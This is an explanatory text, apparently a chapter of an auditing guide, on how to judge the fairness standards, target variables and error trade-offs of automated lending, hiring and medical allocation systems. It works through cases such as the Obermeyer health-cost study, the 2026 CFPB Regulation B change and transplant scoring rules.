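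The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, takes a comparable approach for financial firms. Its 2018 FEAT principles cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under the fairness principles, a firm should be able to justify any automated decisions that systematically disadvantage a person or group, and any use of personal attributes as inputs. Veritas, a consortium of the authority and private firms, turned the principles into an assessment method. It published the fairness part in 2021, extended the method to the other principles in 2022, and released the second version of its software toolkit in 2023.

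A firm that follows the Veritas fairness method first describes the system's business purpose, the people it might disadvantage, and the possible harms and benefits, and uses these to set a fairness objective. It then checks the data and model for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes and plans how to monitor the system. This is the right order for an audit, but the firm still chooses how to measure disadvantage and what counts as a justification, so two banks could follow the method faithfully and apply quite different standards. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed wider guidelines on managing the risks of AI, including generative AI, for all financial institutions.

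### Why priorities need a ranking

Even a bank with unlimited goodwill cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once. The two findings about the bank's warnings show why. Let $p$ be the *base rate*, the share of a group who would default. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of good borrowers whom it flags wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these quantities always satisfy

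$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

The formula follows from counting people. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 30% and 10%. The model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Would repay | 700 | 900 |
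| Defaulters flagged (60% of defaulters) | 180 | 60 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of them defaulters) | 300 | 100 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 120 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 120/700 = 17.1% | 40/900 = 4.4% |

The model is almost four times as likely to flag a good borrower in group A as one in group B, although its precision is the same for both groups and it misses the same share of defaulters. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 4.4% at the same precision, the bank would have to miss about 84% of that group's defaulters. If it instead raised group B's false positive rate to 17.1% and still caught 60% of defaulters, its precision in group B would fall to 28%, so most of the people it flagged there would be good borrowers. Precision, the miss rate and the false positive rate can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a good borrower.

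So the bank has to choose whether to put equal precision first, because it wants a warning to mean the same thing for every group, or equal false positive rates, because it thinks good borrowers should not suffer when other members of their group default more often. The reason base rates differ may affect the choice. Lee, Floridi and Singh point out that discrimination by employers can make a group's income less stable, and a lender may feel less comfortable passing on such a disadvantage than one that results from borrowers' own choices. They add that the two kinds of cause can rarely be separated in practice.

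Fairness also conflicts with other aims. If a bank approves more people from a disadvantaged group and many default, their credit scores fall and they may find it harder to borrow later. Lenders that use browsing history or location to score people with little credit history may widen access, but they ask those people to give up more privacy than established borrowers do. Lawmakers have settled some of these conflicts. Many missed payments disappear from US credit reports after seven years, which makes predictions less accurate but gives borrowers a fresh start.

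A ranking can make one aim a constraint on the others, or it can specify how much of one aim to give up for a gain in another. The bank's sample claim does both, because it bans any use of sex as a factor and sets a limited budget for narrowing the gap in approvals.

### Public weights for donated lungs

The public helped to decide how much weight the US system for allocating donated lungs gives to each of its aims. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the national rules for sharing organs, wanted a single score to replace a system that first sorted candidates into classes, partly by distance from the donor hospital. In 2020 it invited patients, professionals and anyone else to compare the possible aims two at a time and say which was more important and by how much.

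This technique is called the *analytic hierarchy process*. Suppose a participant judges urgency and survival after transplant to be equally important, and each to be three times as important as efficient transport. If $a_{ij}$ is how many times as important aim $i$ is as aim $j$, one standard way of calculating the weight of aim $i$ among $n$ aims is

$$w_i = \frac{(a_{i1}a_{i2}\cdots a_{in})^{1/n}}{\sum_k (a_{k1}a_{k2}\cdots a_{kn})^{1/n}}.$$

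For urgency, the product is 1 × 1 × 3, and its cube root is 1.44. Survival after transplant has the same figure, and transport has 0.48. Dividing each figure by the total of all three gives weights of about 43% for urgency, 43% for survival and 14% for transport. The method can also detect inconsistent answers, as when someone ranks urgency above survival, survival above transport and transport above urgency.

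The network's lung committee treated the answers as advice, and it also used computer simulations of who would receive transplants before it proposed the weights. The new score took effect on 9 March 2023, with a maximum of 100 points:

| Aim | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Helping candidates likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Priority for candidates under 18 | 20 |
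| Helping those who are hard to match because of blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15 |
| Efficient travel and placement | 10 |
| Priority for people who once donated an organ themselves | 5 |

These weights are specific enough to dispute. Being under 18 earns a candidate as many points as moving four-fifths of the way up the urgency scale. The previous score weighted urgency twice as heavily as survival after transplant, while the new one weights them equally.

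Each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 1 for each aim, which is multiplied by the maximum points for that aim. If most candidates had urgency ratings between 0 and 0.2, urgency would separate them by at most 5 points, even though it is nominally worth 25. An auditor should therefore check how widely the ratings vary as well as the weights. Soon after launch, the network also found that candidates with blood type O were receiving fewer transplants than it had intended, and it changed the points for blood type later in 2023.

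### A standard that moved in 2026

An unchanged model can also start or stop meeting a standard because the standard changes. From 1977, Regulation B allowed *disparate impact* claims, which challenge a neutral rule because it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the recent changes, reproduces the old wording. Under that wording, a lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not meet as well. This gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models.

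On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact (the "effects test") from its regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the new text, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. *Disparate treatment*, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, remains illegal.

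The bureau relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. It argued that the Act lacks the language about effects found in the housing and employment laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. It also worried that lenders would start considering race and sex to avoid unequal results. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court was interpreting similar wording when it first accepted disparate impact in employment, that Congress had that decision in mind when it extended the Act in 1976, and that regulators under both parties had agreed for decades that the Act covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does.

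Suppose our bank's model gives points for years at one address, and the bank approves 70% of applicants from one national background and 50% from another. The 20-point gap is the same on 20 July, under the old regulation, and on 21 July, under the new one. Under the old regulation, an auditor would ask whether the address field served a real business need and whether another model could perform as well with a smaller gap. Under the new one, the auditor would look for evidence of why the developers included the field, which is more likely to be in emails and design documents than in the decisions. The old test depended partly on results, as a consequentialist's would, while the new one depends mainly on the lender's reasons.

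Other federal agencies moved in the same direction. The housing department had already proposed in January to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. In August, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. Some states moved to strengthen protections instead. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May. By early September, California's legislators had passed a bill that would let the state increase enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

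Civil rights groups have asked the courts to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed a case in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second challenge to the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Courts can reject the bureau's reading of the Act, so even a lender that follows the new regulation cannot be certain that its model is lawful.

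For now, the legal standard depends on the type of loan and the state. A mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Someone who wants an unsecured $10,000 loan may have to rely on state law, if their state allows such claims. An auditor should record the date, state and product, and report the 20-point gap separately from any conclusion about whether it is legal, because only the conclusion may need revision if a court restores the old rule.

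### European duties with later dates

European Union lawmakers have kept the main duties for high-risk AI systems but postponed them. The AI Act of 2024 classes a system as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, filters or ranks job applicants, or sets priorities among emergency patients. It treats AI in many medical devices the same way, because those devices need approval from an outside body. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organizations that use these systems will have to assign competent staff to that oversight. Before first using a scoring system, a lender will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

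An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for credit, hiring and emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

Most of the postponed duties concern procedure. An auditor will be able to check whether a developer examined its data for bias, but the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups. A deployer that wants a testable claim will still have to choose its own measure and tolerance, within the limits of discrimination law.

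### When law, company and public disagree

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It answered policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law". If the question was what Congress enacted in the 1970s, the number of opposing comments could not answer it, though critics dispute the bureau's reading of the law. The transplant network asked how much each aim *should* count, which is a question about values, so the public's answers were relevant. In both cases the respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample, so an auditor should be cautious about calling their answers the public's priorities.

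A company's stated priorities can also conflict with the law. Some lenders have run special credit programmes for groups they considered underserved, but the 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A bank that had promised a programme for Black homebuyers on that basis can no longer lawfully keep its promise, and an auditor should report a conflict between the promise and the law rather than simply a failure by the bank.

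The opposite case, in which a lawful model breaks a bank's own published policy, is probably more common. If a bank promised in 2025 to avoid neutral rules that shut out minority applicants, the new regulation does not release it from that promise, even if its model is now lawful. An auditor would miss the breach by testing only for legality, or by letting the bank redefine "fairly" as "legally" after seeing the results.

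A reasonable approach is to treat the law as a set of limits, hold the deployer to its published commitments within them, and use public views where both leave the question open. Public views deserve more weight when people can't go elsewhere. A patient who needs a lung can't choose another national transplant network the way a borrower can try another bank. Public views also need limits, because a majority could vote to put an unpopular minority last. The transplant network reduced this risk by choosing the aims itself before asking anyone to compare them. But this gave the network considerable power, since participants could not give weight to an aim it had left out.

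## Finding out whose good the system pursues

Once the standard is in writing, an auditor can ask what the system's deployer is trying to increase, and for whom. A lender or an insurer may be maximising only its own good, or a rough substitute for it that happened to be in the database.

### How to read an objective

The auditor first finds the target variable. Design documents usually name it, and if they don't, the training data will have a column that records the outcome of each past case. Product names are a poor guide, because a "health risk score" may predict spending, and a "talent score" may predict which applicants recruiters will click on.

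A system's *objective* is its target variable together with the rule for acting on the predictions. An auditor needs to know both, because deployers can use the same prediction for opposite purposes. A hospital that predicts which patients will cost the most can offer them extra nursing, while an insurer with the same predictions could try to avoid covering them.

The auditor can then ask whose gain the objective measures, what it leaves out and what period it covers. Suppose our bank predicts default within two years and lends whenever it expects a profit. Its objective measures the bank's own gain and leaves out what borrowers do with the money, how hard they find it to repay, and what happens to their dependants. Because it covers only two years, a borrower who keeps up payments for that long and then goes bankrupt counts as a success.

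Finally, the auditor compares the target with a better measure of the same good. It would be unfair to fault a model of repayment for failing to measure health, but a hospital that says it is finding its sickest patients should accept a direct measure of sickness. If $S$ is the system's score and $G$ is the better measure, the auditor checks whether

$$E[G \mid S = s, \text{group A}] = E[G \mid S = s, \text{group B}]$$

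at each score $s$. Patients with the same score should be equally sick on average, whichever group they belong to. If they aren't, the target is a poor substitute for the good that the deployer claims to pursue, and the size of the gap shows who loses by it.

If the system is a language model with no target variable, the auditor has to work from the deployer's instructions and the model's choices.

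### Maximising is not yet utilitarian

Three people each apply for a $10,000 loan. One would pay on schedule, one would often pay late and incur $900 in fees, and one would repay early and save most of the interest. As before, the bank loses $6,000 on a default. The figures are invented, and the last column shows each borrower's expected gain from the loan after all its costs.

| Borrower | Risk of default | Bank's income if the loan is repaid | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected gain |
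|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on schedule | 4% | $600 | $336 | $800 |
| Pays late | 8% | $1,500 | $900 | −$700 |
| Repays early | 2% | $200 | $76 | $500 |

A bank would rank the early payer first and the late payer last if it wanted to minimise defaults. It would reverse that order to maximise profit, even though the late payer is the only one of the three who can expect to end up worse off. If nobody else was affected and a dollar was worth the same to the bank and the borrower, a utilitarian would add the last two columns and rank the punctual borrower first ($1,136), the early payer second ($576) and the late payer last ($200).

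The profit-maximising bank has some interest in how its borrowers fare, but only insofar as it affects repayment. To find out whether the bank gives their welfare any further weight, an auditor can look for choices that move money between the bank and its borrowers. Suppose the bank could text the late payer before each due date, and that this would cut her fees from $900 to $100 without changing her risk of default. The bank's expected profit would fall by $736, which is 92% of $800, and her expected gain would rise by the same amount. A utilitarian would send the texts, because money usually matters more to someone who is short of it than to a bank, but a bank that cared only about profit would not. The test works only if the reminders don't prevent defaults, since otherwise the bank would have a financial reason to send them.

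Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, set out what a consequentialist would want to know about a system like this. In their formulation, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, v(s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after $t+1$ steps and $v$ is its value. For a utilitarian, $v$ is the sum of everyone's well-being. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate results count, and at 1 the distant future counts as much as tomorrow. People who accept this formula can still disagree about how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and how much weight the future deserves.

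By this standard, most fairness measures are consequentialist only in a very restricted sense. Card and Smith point out that these measures cover only the people being decided about, include only the immediate result (a discount factor of 0), and reduce everything that matters to one statistic. Our bank's promise to approve good female borrowers at nearly the same rate as good male ones has all three limits. One approved loan might pay for training that improves a family's prospects, and another might lead to financial ruin a few years later, but the bank would count each as one approval. Card and Smith cite the subprime mortgage crisis as a reminder of what can happen when lenders ignore long-term and systemic effects.

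A consequentialist would therefore ask how the decisions affect people who never apply, such as an applicant's children and neighbours. They would compare the system with every alternative, including not automating the decision, and ask what happens when a single policy replaces many human decision-makers. An applicant whom one loan officer misjudged could once try another, but if every branch runs the same model, it will repeat the mistake at each of them.

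Card and Smith don't think anyone can carry out this calculation in full. Well-being is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, and predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. They conclude that choosing a measure of value is a political act, and that decision-makers should seek a wide range of views when making that choice. It would therefore be unreasonable to fail a bank for not adding up everyone's welfare, but an auditor can still report whose welfare the bank counted.

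A developer who aims only for accuracy makes a similar choice without noticing. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that average accuracy has the same mathematical form as a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to rank outcomes for a society. It is the function for a world in which people benefit only from correct predictions, everyone benefits equally, and everyone has the same weight. This describes lending poorly, because an applicant whom the bank correctly refuses still doesn't get a loan.

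Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that has funds to help some students pass a final exam. It trains a model on earlier programmes and picks the students for whom help is most likely to work. This maximises the number of passes, but the school has not considered how much each student would gain from passing. Some of those it picks may not want to take part, which would leave places empty.

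### Better predictions for lenders

A lender that predicts default more accurately will sometimes help borrowers as a side effect. An IMF article on the ethics of data-driven lending cites estimates that nearly 15% of people in the United States and 10% in Britain have little or no credit history, which makes it hard for them to borrow affordably. New kinds of data may show that many of them are good risks. If so, a bank that cared only about profit would make them the same loans as one that wanted to widen access.

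The same article describes cases where the two interests diverge. Lenders can use detailed data to find the most vulnerable customers and make them poor offers. Better predictions can also raise prices for riskier borrowers who used to be undercharged because lenders couldn't tell them apart from safer ones. An auditor learns little about a bank's objective from cases where the interests align, and should concentrate on those where they diverge, checking whether the bank offers bad deals to customers it can identify as likely to accept them.

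Whether the model predicts default or profit matters most here. A model that predicts profit automatically finds people who will pay too much, while a model that predicts default is of little direct use for finding them. An auditor can check for this by looking up the customers the profit model ranks highest in the lender's records and looking for signs of hardship, such as repeated late fees, requests for more time, or new loans taken out to repay old ones.

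### When cost stood in for need

The best evidence on target variables comes from American medicine. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

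Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as patients' later health and costs. Outside researchers almost never get all of this. Their sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

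Although the developer had left race out of the inputs, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

The cause was the target variable. The hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble with transport or time off work, discrimination, and lower trust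 in doctors. People who don't get the care they need cost less, so a model that predicts cost correctly will underestimate their need.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is reliable and well measured. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared the model's scores with health itself.

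They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way and without race, changing only what each model predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model put at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
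|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have had some reason to prefer the original target. Choosing between the first row and the last means choosing between the payer's good and the patients', though avoidable costs come close to serving both.

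Obermeyer and colleagues' most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which the Black share of the patients the hospital identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions that year, which no hospital can know in advance, so the 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a developer could have achieved at the time.

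Even a perfect measure of need would not make the programme utilitarian, because a utilitarian would give places to the patients who would *benefit* most, and extra nursing does not always help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that it does, because benefit is much harder to predict than need. To predict it, a developer would have to estimate how each patient would do with the programme and without it. Some people would give priority to the sickest even if this somewhat reduced the total benefit. An auditor should find out whether a hospital treats need as a stand-in for benefit or as a reason in itself. A count of chronic conditions is a rough measure of both need and benefit, since it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

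### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to change only the prediction target, from cost to an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

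Researchers have since made checking target variables routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* offers a way to compare possible targets before building a full model. It tested total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions on a sample of 1,024 patients. The sample was only 3% of the available data, but it was enough to identify which target would produce the least bias. This is useful to auditors, who rarely get all of a hospital's records.

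*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined the inputs to the same programmes. When a model's target is flawed, adding an input can make the model worse, although developers usually assume that more information helps. This can happen when the input is correlated with the target in one direction and with the outcome that matters in the other. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are sicker than others with similar records but cost less because they go less often. Adding distance would improve predictions of cost and push these patients further down the list. An auditor who finds a poor target should therefore check the inputs too.

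Even so, deployers may not have changed their practice. In a 2025 survey across 16 US states, 84% of health insurers reported using AI, according to KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. An auditor has to ask each of these insurers what its models predict.

### What hiring systems treat as a good employee

No study of hiring has had the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had. In 2020 Manish Raghavan and colleagues reviewed what 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments had disclosed about their products, and found that some built custom models from data on a client's own staff. That makes the client's idea of a good employee the target, including whatever is wrong with it. These are four common choices:

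| Target variable | Who counts as a good employee | Whom the employer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Someone like the people whom earlier managers chose | People whom those managers wrongly rejected |
| Recruiters' clicks | Someone whose profile attracts attention | Able people with plain or unusual profiles |
| Performance ratings | Someone whom supervisors rate highly | People whose good work supervisors overlook |
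| Retention | Someone who stays | Excellent people who soon move on |

Past hires and clicks are the weakest of these, because they record what people thought of an applicant before anyone had seen them work. Clicks may not even measure the employer's gain, since a job site that earns money when recruiters use it benefits from showing them profiles they will open.

Ratings at least reflect some experience of the person's work, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that racial and gender bias affects supervisors' ratings as well as hiring decisions. An auditor can apply the check that worked for health costs. Suppose two groups of warehouse staff each pack 100 orders an hour with the same number of mistakes, but supervisors give one group an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the other 3.8. A model that predicted ratings perfectly would reproduce that gap. Training the model on the number of correct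 orders instead would remove the gap, but the model would then give staff no credit for time spent helping colleagues. Many jobs have no measure as clear as orders packed. For those, an auditor could ask assessors to mark samples of work without knowing who did them.

Retention is harder to judge. Replacing staff is expensive, so an employer gains when people stay. But people also stay in jobs they dislike, so a model that predicts retention may learn to favour applicants with few other options. If a good employee leaves after ten months for a much better job, the model counts that as a failure, though a utilitarian might well call it a success if her gain was greater than the cost of replacing her.

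None of the four targets includes what the job is worth to the applicant. If two people would do a job equally well, but one has three other offers and the other has been out of work for a year, a utilitarian recruiter would have a reason to choose the second. A recruiter who looks only at predicted performance would have no such reason, and some would hold the year out of work against her. Most employers would say that weighing this isn't their role, and an auditor can accept that and still decline to call their systems utilitarian.

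### Choosing a patient's goal for them

In medicine, a system may pursue a real good that is not the one the patient wants most. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) examines programs that recommend treatments, using IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer care system, as her example. She argues that if the value judgements in such a program are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to the paternalism of doctors who decided what was best for their patients. The program's ranking of treatments would not be based on the patient's own values, and doctor and patient might not notice that it involved values at all.

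If treatment A offers 30 months of survival on average with severe side effects, and treatment B offers 24 months with mild ones, a program that ranks treatments by expected survival will recommend A to everybody. If a patient regards a month on A as worth 60% of a month in good health, and a month on B as worth 85%, then A gives her the equivalent of 18 good months and B gives her 20.4, so she should prefer B. Another patient, who wants above all to live to see a grandchild born, might choose A. Ranking treatments by an average patient's trade-off between length and quality of life would suit the first patient better but could still be wrong for the second.

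Critics have replied that a program which gives advice doesn't make the decision, and that with enough data the advice could become more personal. Both points are fair, but the order in which a program lists the options can influence people who are free to ignore it, and more data about tumours won't reveal what a patient wants from the time she has left. McDougall wants the technology to be *value-flexible*, so that it responds to each patient's goals, and thinks it could then help patients and doctors decide together. The auditor needs to establish whether the program has the same target for every patient, and whether anyone tells patients what it is.

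### Where the counting stops

The period that an objective covers can matter as much as what it measures. Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many of the livers from deceased donors. The score estimates how long a patient would survive with a transplant and subtracts how long they would survive without one. This is closer to a utilitarian objective than anything else in this section because it measures benefit to patients rather than need or cost, but it counts only the next five years.

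Critics have objected that the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. An invented example shows how this could happen:

| Patient | Years gained within 5 years | Years gained within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.6 − 3.5 = 1.1 | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| Aged 62 | 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

The five-year rule puts the older patient first because most of what the younger patient could gain comes after five years. A thirty-year rule would put the younger patient first. In Card and Smith's terms, the score uses a discount factor of 1 for five years and 0 after that.

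The limit has a reasonable defence. Survival forecasts are much less reliable over thirty years than over five, and the older patient will probably die soon without a transplant, while the younger one may live long enough to receive another offer. But the younger patient could keep losing the same comparison to new older patients until he was very ill himself. A longer window would favour the young just as systematically, so the choice of five years is a judgement about how much age should matter. The US lung network made such a judgement openly when it gave candidates under 18 extra points. If a time horizon has a similar effect that nobody has announced, an auditor should calculate the ranking under several horizons and report who moves up or down.

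### The case for narrow targets

Many developers would reply that a narrow target is an advantage. Spending appears on every insurance claim, in the same units for every patient, and *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, in Scientific American, describes it as a common benchmark for medical need. A bank can check a prediction of default against what happened, but nobody could check a prediction of a borrower's overall well-being. A bank that tried to maximise its customers' welfare would also have to decide what was good for them, and could refuse a loan for a purpose it thought foolish.

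On this view, other people should look after the other aims. Legislators limit what lenders can do, doctors override scores that look wrong, and governments use taxes and benefits to help people who do badly. The manufacturer in the cost study took this position. According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, it stressed that its model was accurate for its original purpose and called on its customers, the hospitals and health systems, to make sure underserved patients received effective care.

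The argument that a broader target is too hard to measure is strong against a target like "overall well-being" but weak in the case of health costs. The hospital already had records of patients' chronic conditions, and Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on them as easily as on cost. An auditor should look for a better target in the deployer's existing data before accepting that the deployer had to use a narrow one.

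An auditor can check whether people do their part in this division of labour. At this hospital, the doctors were supposed to supply the judgement that the score lacked. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those among them with the most predicted chronic conditions, it would have been 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the problem, perhaps because the software had already selected which patients to bring to their attention.

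A lender has a better defence, because people don't expect a bank to be a charity and the law restricts what it may do for profit. But those restrictions can change. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, and a bank that relied on the old rule to protect minority applicants would have to find another way to protect them. The defence also fails if the bank has promised to serve more than its own profit. A bank that advertises loans "that put your needs first" has accepted some responsibility for its customers' interests and can't leave all of it to Congress.

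The auditor might report that the bank maximises its own expected profit over two years, takes borrowers into account only through their repayments and fees, and relies on its loan officers to notice hardship. The claim about loan officers needs evidence from their actual overrides. The other two claims describe the bank's goal, but not yet how many good borrowers it is willing to turn away to avoid one default.

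## Recovering how errors and people are weighed

A bank that refuses everyone with a default risk above 15% is prepared to turn away about 85 good borrowers to avoid 15 defaults. At the cut-off, the bank does equally well by approving or refusing, so one default is as bad for it as losing about 5.7 good borrowers. An auditor can calculate this ratio even if the bank has never written it down. Similar calculations can show how much the bank cares about what happens to its borrowers, and whether it counts a gain to one of them as much as an equal gain to another.

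### The price of an error

As with the earlier \$10,000 loan, a bank that gains $g$ on a repaid loan and loses $L$ on a default does best to approve default risks below $g/(g+L)$. If $g$ is \$1,500 and $L$ is \$8,500, the cut-off is 15%. An auditor who knows the cut-off, $t$, but not the bank's costs can work backwards:

$$\frac{L}{g} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

By the same arithmetic, an employer that interviews anyone with at least a 20% chance of being suitable treats missing a good candidate as four times as bad as wasting an interview.

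So far only the bank's money counts. Suppose that a borrower who repays gains \$2,000 from having had the loan, and that a default costs the borrower \$3,000 in fees, stress and lost access to credit. The auditor can add these to the bank's own gain and loss, and then try a much larger harm:

| Whose interests count | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's | $1,500 | $8,500 | 15% |
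| The bank's and the borrower's, with a default harm of $3,000 | $3,500 | $11,500 | 23.3% |
| The bank's and the borrower's, with a default harm of $20,000 | $3,500 | $28,500 | 10.9% |

Counting the borrower's gains and losses makes the bank approve more people in the second row and fewer in the third. With these figures, the effect reverses when a default costs the borrower about \$11,300. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lender who approves more people cares more about them.

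If the auditor has estimates of all four amounts, the cut-off also shows how much the borrower counts. Let $B$ be the borrower's gain from a repaid loan, $H$ the harm of a default, and $w$ the weight the bank gives to a dollar of the borrower's compared with a dollar of its own. At the cut-off, the gains and losses cancel out:

$$(1-t)g - tL + w\,[(1-t)B - tH] = 0.$$

Suppose the bank approves people with a default risk of up to 20%, and that a default costs the borrower \$3,000. The bank expects to lose \$500 on an applicant at the cut-off, and the applicant expects to gain \$1,000. The bank gives up \$500 to provide \$1,000, so $w$ is 0.5. A bank that cared only about profit would have a $w$ of 0, and a utilitarian bank would have a $w$ of 1.

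This result depends on an accurate estimate of harm. If a default costs the borrower \$20,000, an applicant with a 20% risk expects to lose \$2,400 by borrowing. The bank would then be losing money on loans that also hurt the people who take them, which no positive weight can explain. It might be trying to gain market share, or have misestimated its costs.

### Other reasons for a high or low cut-off

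A lender that charges high interest can accept the same default risks as a generous one. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, use a simplified example in which a bank earns the interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan on a default. A bank that charges an interest rate of $z$ should then accept default risks up to $z/(1+z)$, whatever the size of the loan. At 10% interest the cut-off is 9.1%, and at 25% it is 20%. An auditor therefore needs the lender's accounts to tell whether a 20% cut-off reflects high interest or a willingness to accept losses for borrowers' sake.

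Cut-offs can also differ between applicants who are given equal weight. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for a decision-maker's best cut-off, in which each cost may depend on the applicant's features. If one applicant offers collateral that reduces the bank's loss from \$8,500 to \$3,500, her cut-off rises from 15% to 30%.

The auditor should also check that the model's scores match actual default rates. If people scored at the 15% cut-off default only 10% of the time, the bank is acting as if a default were nine times as bad as a lost good borrower, even if its documents imply a different ratio. The auditor should calculate the ratio from the actual default rate among borrowers just inside the cut-off. The average rate for all approved borrowers is lower and would make the bank look more cautious than it is. The ratio means little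 where capacity sets the cut-off, as with the recruiter's twenty interview slots.

### Missed illness and needless treatment

Doctors act when a risk is above the cut-off rather than below it, but the odds work the same way. Treating everyone with at least a 10% risk of a disease implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, because the odds at the cut-off are 1 to 9. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer.

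Decision curve analysis is a method for judging whether a medical model is worth using, given how bad each kind of error is. Researchers choose a cut-off $t$ and calculate the model's *net benefit*, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines as

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t},$$

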